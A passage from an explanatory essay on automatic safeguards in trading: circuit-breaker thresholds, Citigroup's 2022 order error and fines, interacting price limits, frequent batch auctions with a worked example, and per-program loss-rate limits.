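This was not real-time opacity in the strict sense, since the final window had shown a total more than 3,000 times too large. But a hard limit works whether the operator lacks the information or fails to look at it, while warnings work only if someone reads them, and 711 at once discourage reading. Eleven days later, Citigroup added a $4 billion limit on baskets in London. The two regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

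### Where automatic limits fail

A limit's usefulness depends on where its threshold is set. In October 1997, the market-wide breaker halted trading after a fall of only 4.54 percent, and a second halt closed the market early. Regulators and exchanges thought this far too sensitive and raised the thresholds to 10, 20 and 30 percent. In the Flash Crash, the Dow fell 9.16 percent without triggering a halt, as Schapiro (2010) noted in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*. Even a 10 percent fall would not have halted trading, because the lowest threshold did not apply after 2:30 p.m. Exchanges later lowered the thresholds to their present levels.

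A fixed limit can also become unsuitable when conditions change. One of Citigroup's controls suspended orders for a share if its price moved too far after the order arrived. Staff raised this limit from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices volatile, and nobody reviewed it until after the mistake in 2022. The FCA found that the 5 percent limit would have suspended more of the orders.

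Some faults cause losses without exceeding any limit. If a firm stops any program that loses more than $10,000 a minute, one that loses $9,000 a minute can run all day and lose about $3.5 million. A second limit of $1 million a day would stop it after 111 minutes. Lowering both limits would also stop more programs whose losses are normal. At Citigroup, orders worth $24.6 billion had not triggered a suspension when the trader cancelled them.

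Stopping can also cause harm, as it did when power plants disconnected in Spain and when trading programs shut off in the Flash Crash. In the formula for when to stop, *C* has to include the harm to others. The firm or plant that sets the limit may not bear that harm, and so may leave it out.

Safeguards can also interfere with one another, as they did in August 2015. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found that the pull of price limits on individual shares increased sixfold, by one measure, when the index came within 3 percent of a market-wide halt. This is weak evidence because it comes from a small group of shares. In March 2020, many shares paused again soon after the market-wide halts ended. This happened most often on 16 March, when few shares had opened before the halt.

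Better coordination can reduce this problem. Some exchanges now extend a fund's reopening auction if its price would otherwise fall outside a set range. The MWCB Working Group found that funds with this arrangement were less likely to pause again in March 2020, though exchanges list different funds, which may explain some of the gap. Firms can also test their safeguards together. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately instead of following trades through all of them.

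### Slowing trading down

Markets could also follow Bainbridge's advice and make decisions more slowly. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for a fixed interval, perhaps a tenth of a second or a second, then carry out all the trades at a single price.

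Suppose that in one interval, buyers want 100 shares at up to $10.02, 200 at up to $10.01 and 300 at up to $10.00. Sellers offer 150 shares at $9.99 or more, 100 at $10.00 or more and 200 at $10.01 or more. At $10.00, buyers want 600 shares but sellers offer 250, so only 250 can trade. At $10.01, buyers want 300 and sellers offer 450, so 300 can trade. The auction price is $10.01, because more shares can trade at that price than at any other. Arriving a millisecond before other orders in the interval gives an order no advantage.

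The main purpose of batch auctions is to end a wasteful race for speed. Budish and his colleagues found that price gaps between the E-mini and SPY typically lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 but only 7 milliseconds in 2011, because faster traders were closing them. Batching would also let more buyers' orders arrive before a sudden large sale moved the price. But auctions every second would be too fast for an operator who needs minutes to diagnose a fault. The auctions would have had to be several minutes apart to give the two people at the trading firm a realistic chance.

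The cost of waiting grows with the interval. Suppose a share's price typically moves by 1 percent over a trading day of six and a half hours. If its movements are independent from one moment to the next, the typical movement grows with the square root of time. It is about 0.0065 percent over one second, or $650 on a $10 million order, and about 0.11 percent over five minutes, or $11,000. The price may move in the trader's favour, so this is a risk rather than an average loss, but market makers would probably charge for bearing it. They would also have to wait up to five minutes to hedge.

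An exchange that slows down alone may also lose business to faster ones. Some people thought this happened when the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading during the Flash Crash. Taiwan's stock exchange ran auctions every few seconds for years, but switched to continuous trading in March 2020.

Slowing down one program is usually less disruptive than slowing down a whole market. If a firm can accept a loss of *L* and its operators need *T* minutes to detect a fault, diagnose it and respond, the program should not be able to lose more than *L*/*T* a minute. For a loss of $1 million and a response time of ten minutes, that is $100,000 a minute. The firm cannot control this rate exactly, because losses depend on prices, but it can limit how much the program buys and sells. At Citigroup, the algorithm's slow schedule had much the same effect. The limit can also hurt the firm, since a market maker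 may need to sell quickly when bad news arrives. A firm could let staff raise the limit on such days, though they might forget to lower it again.
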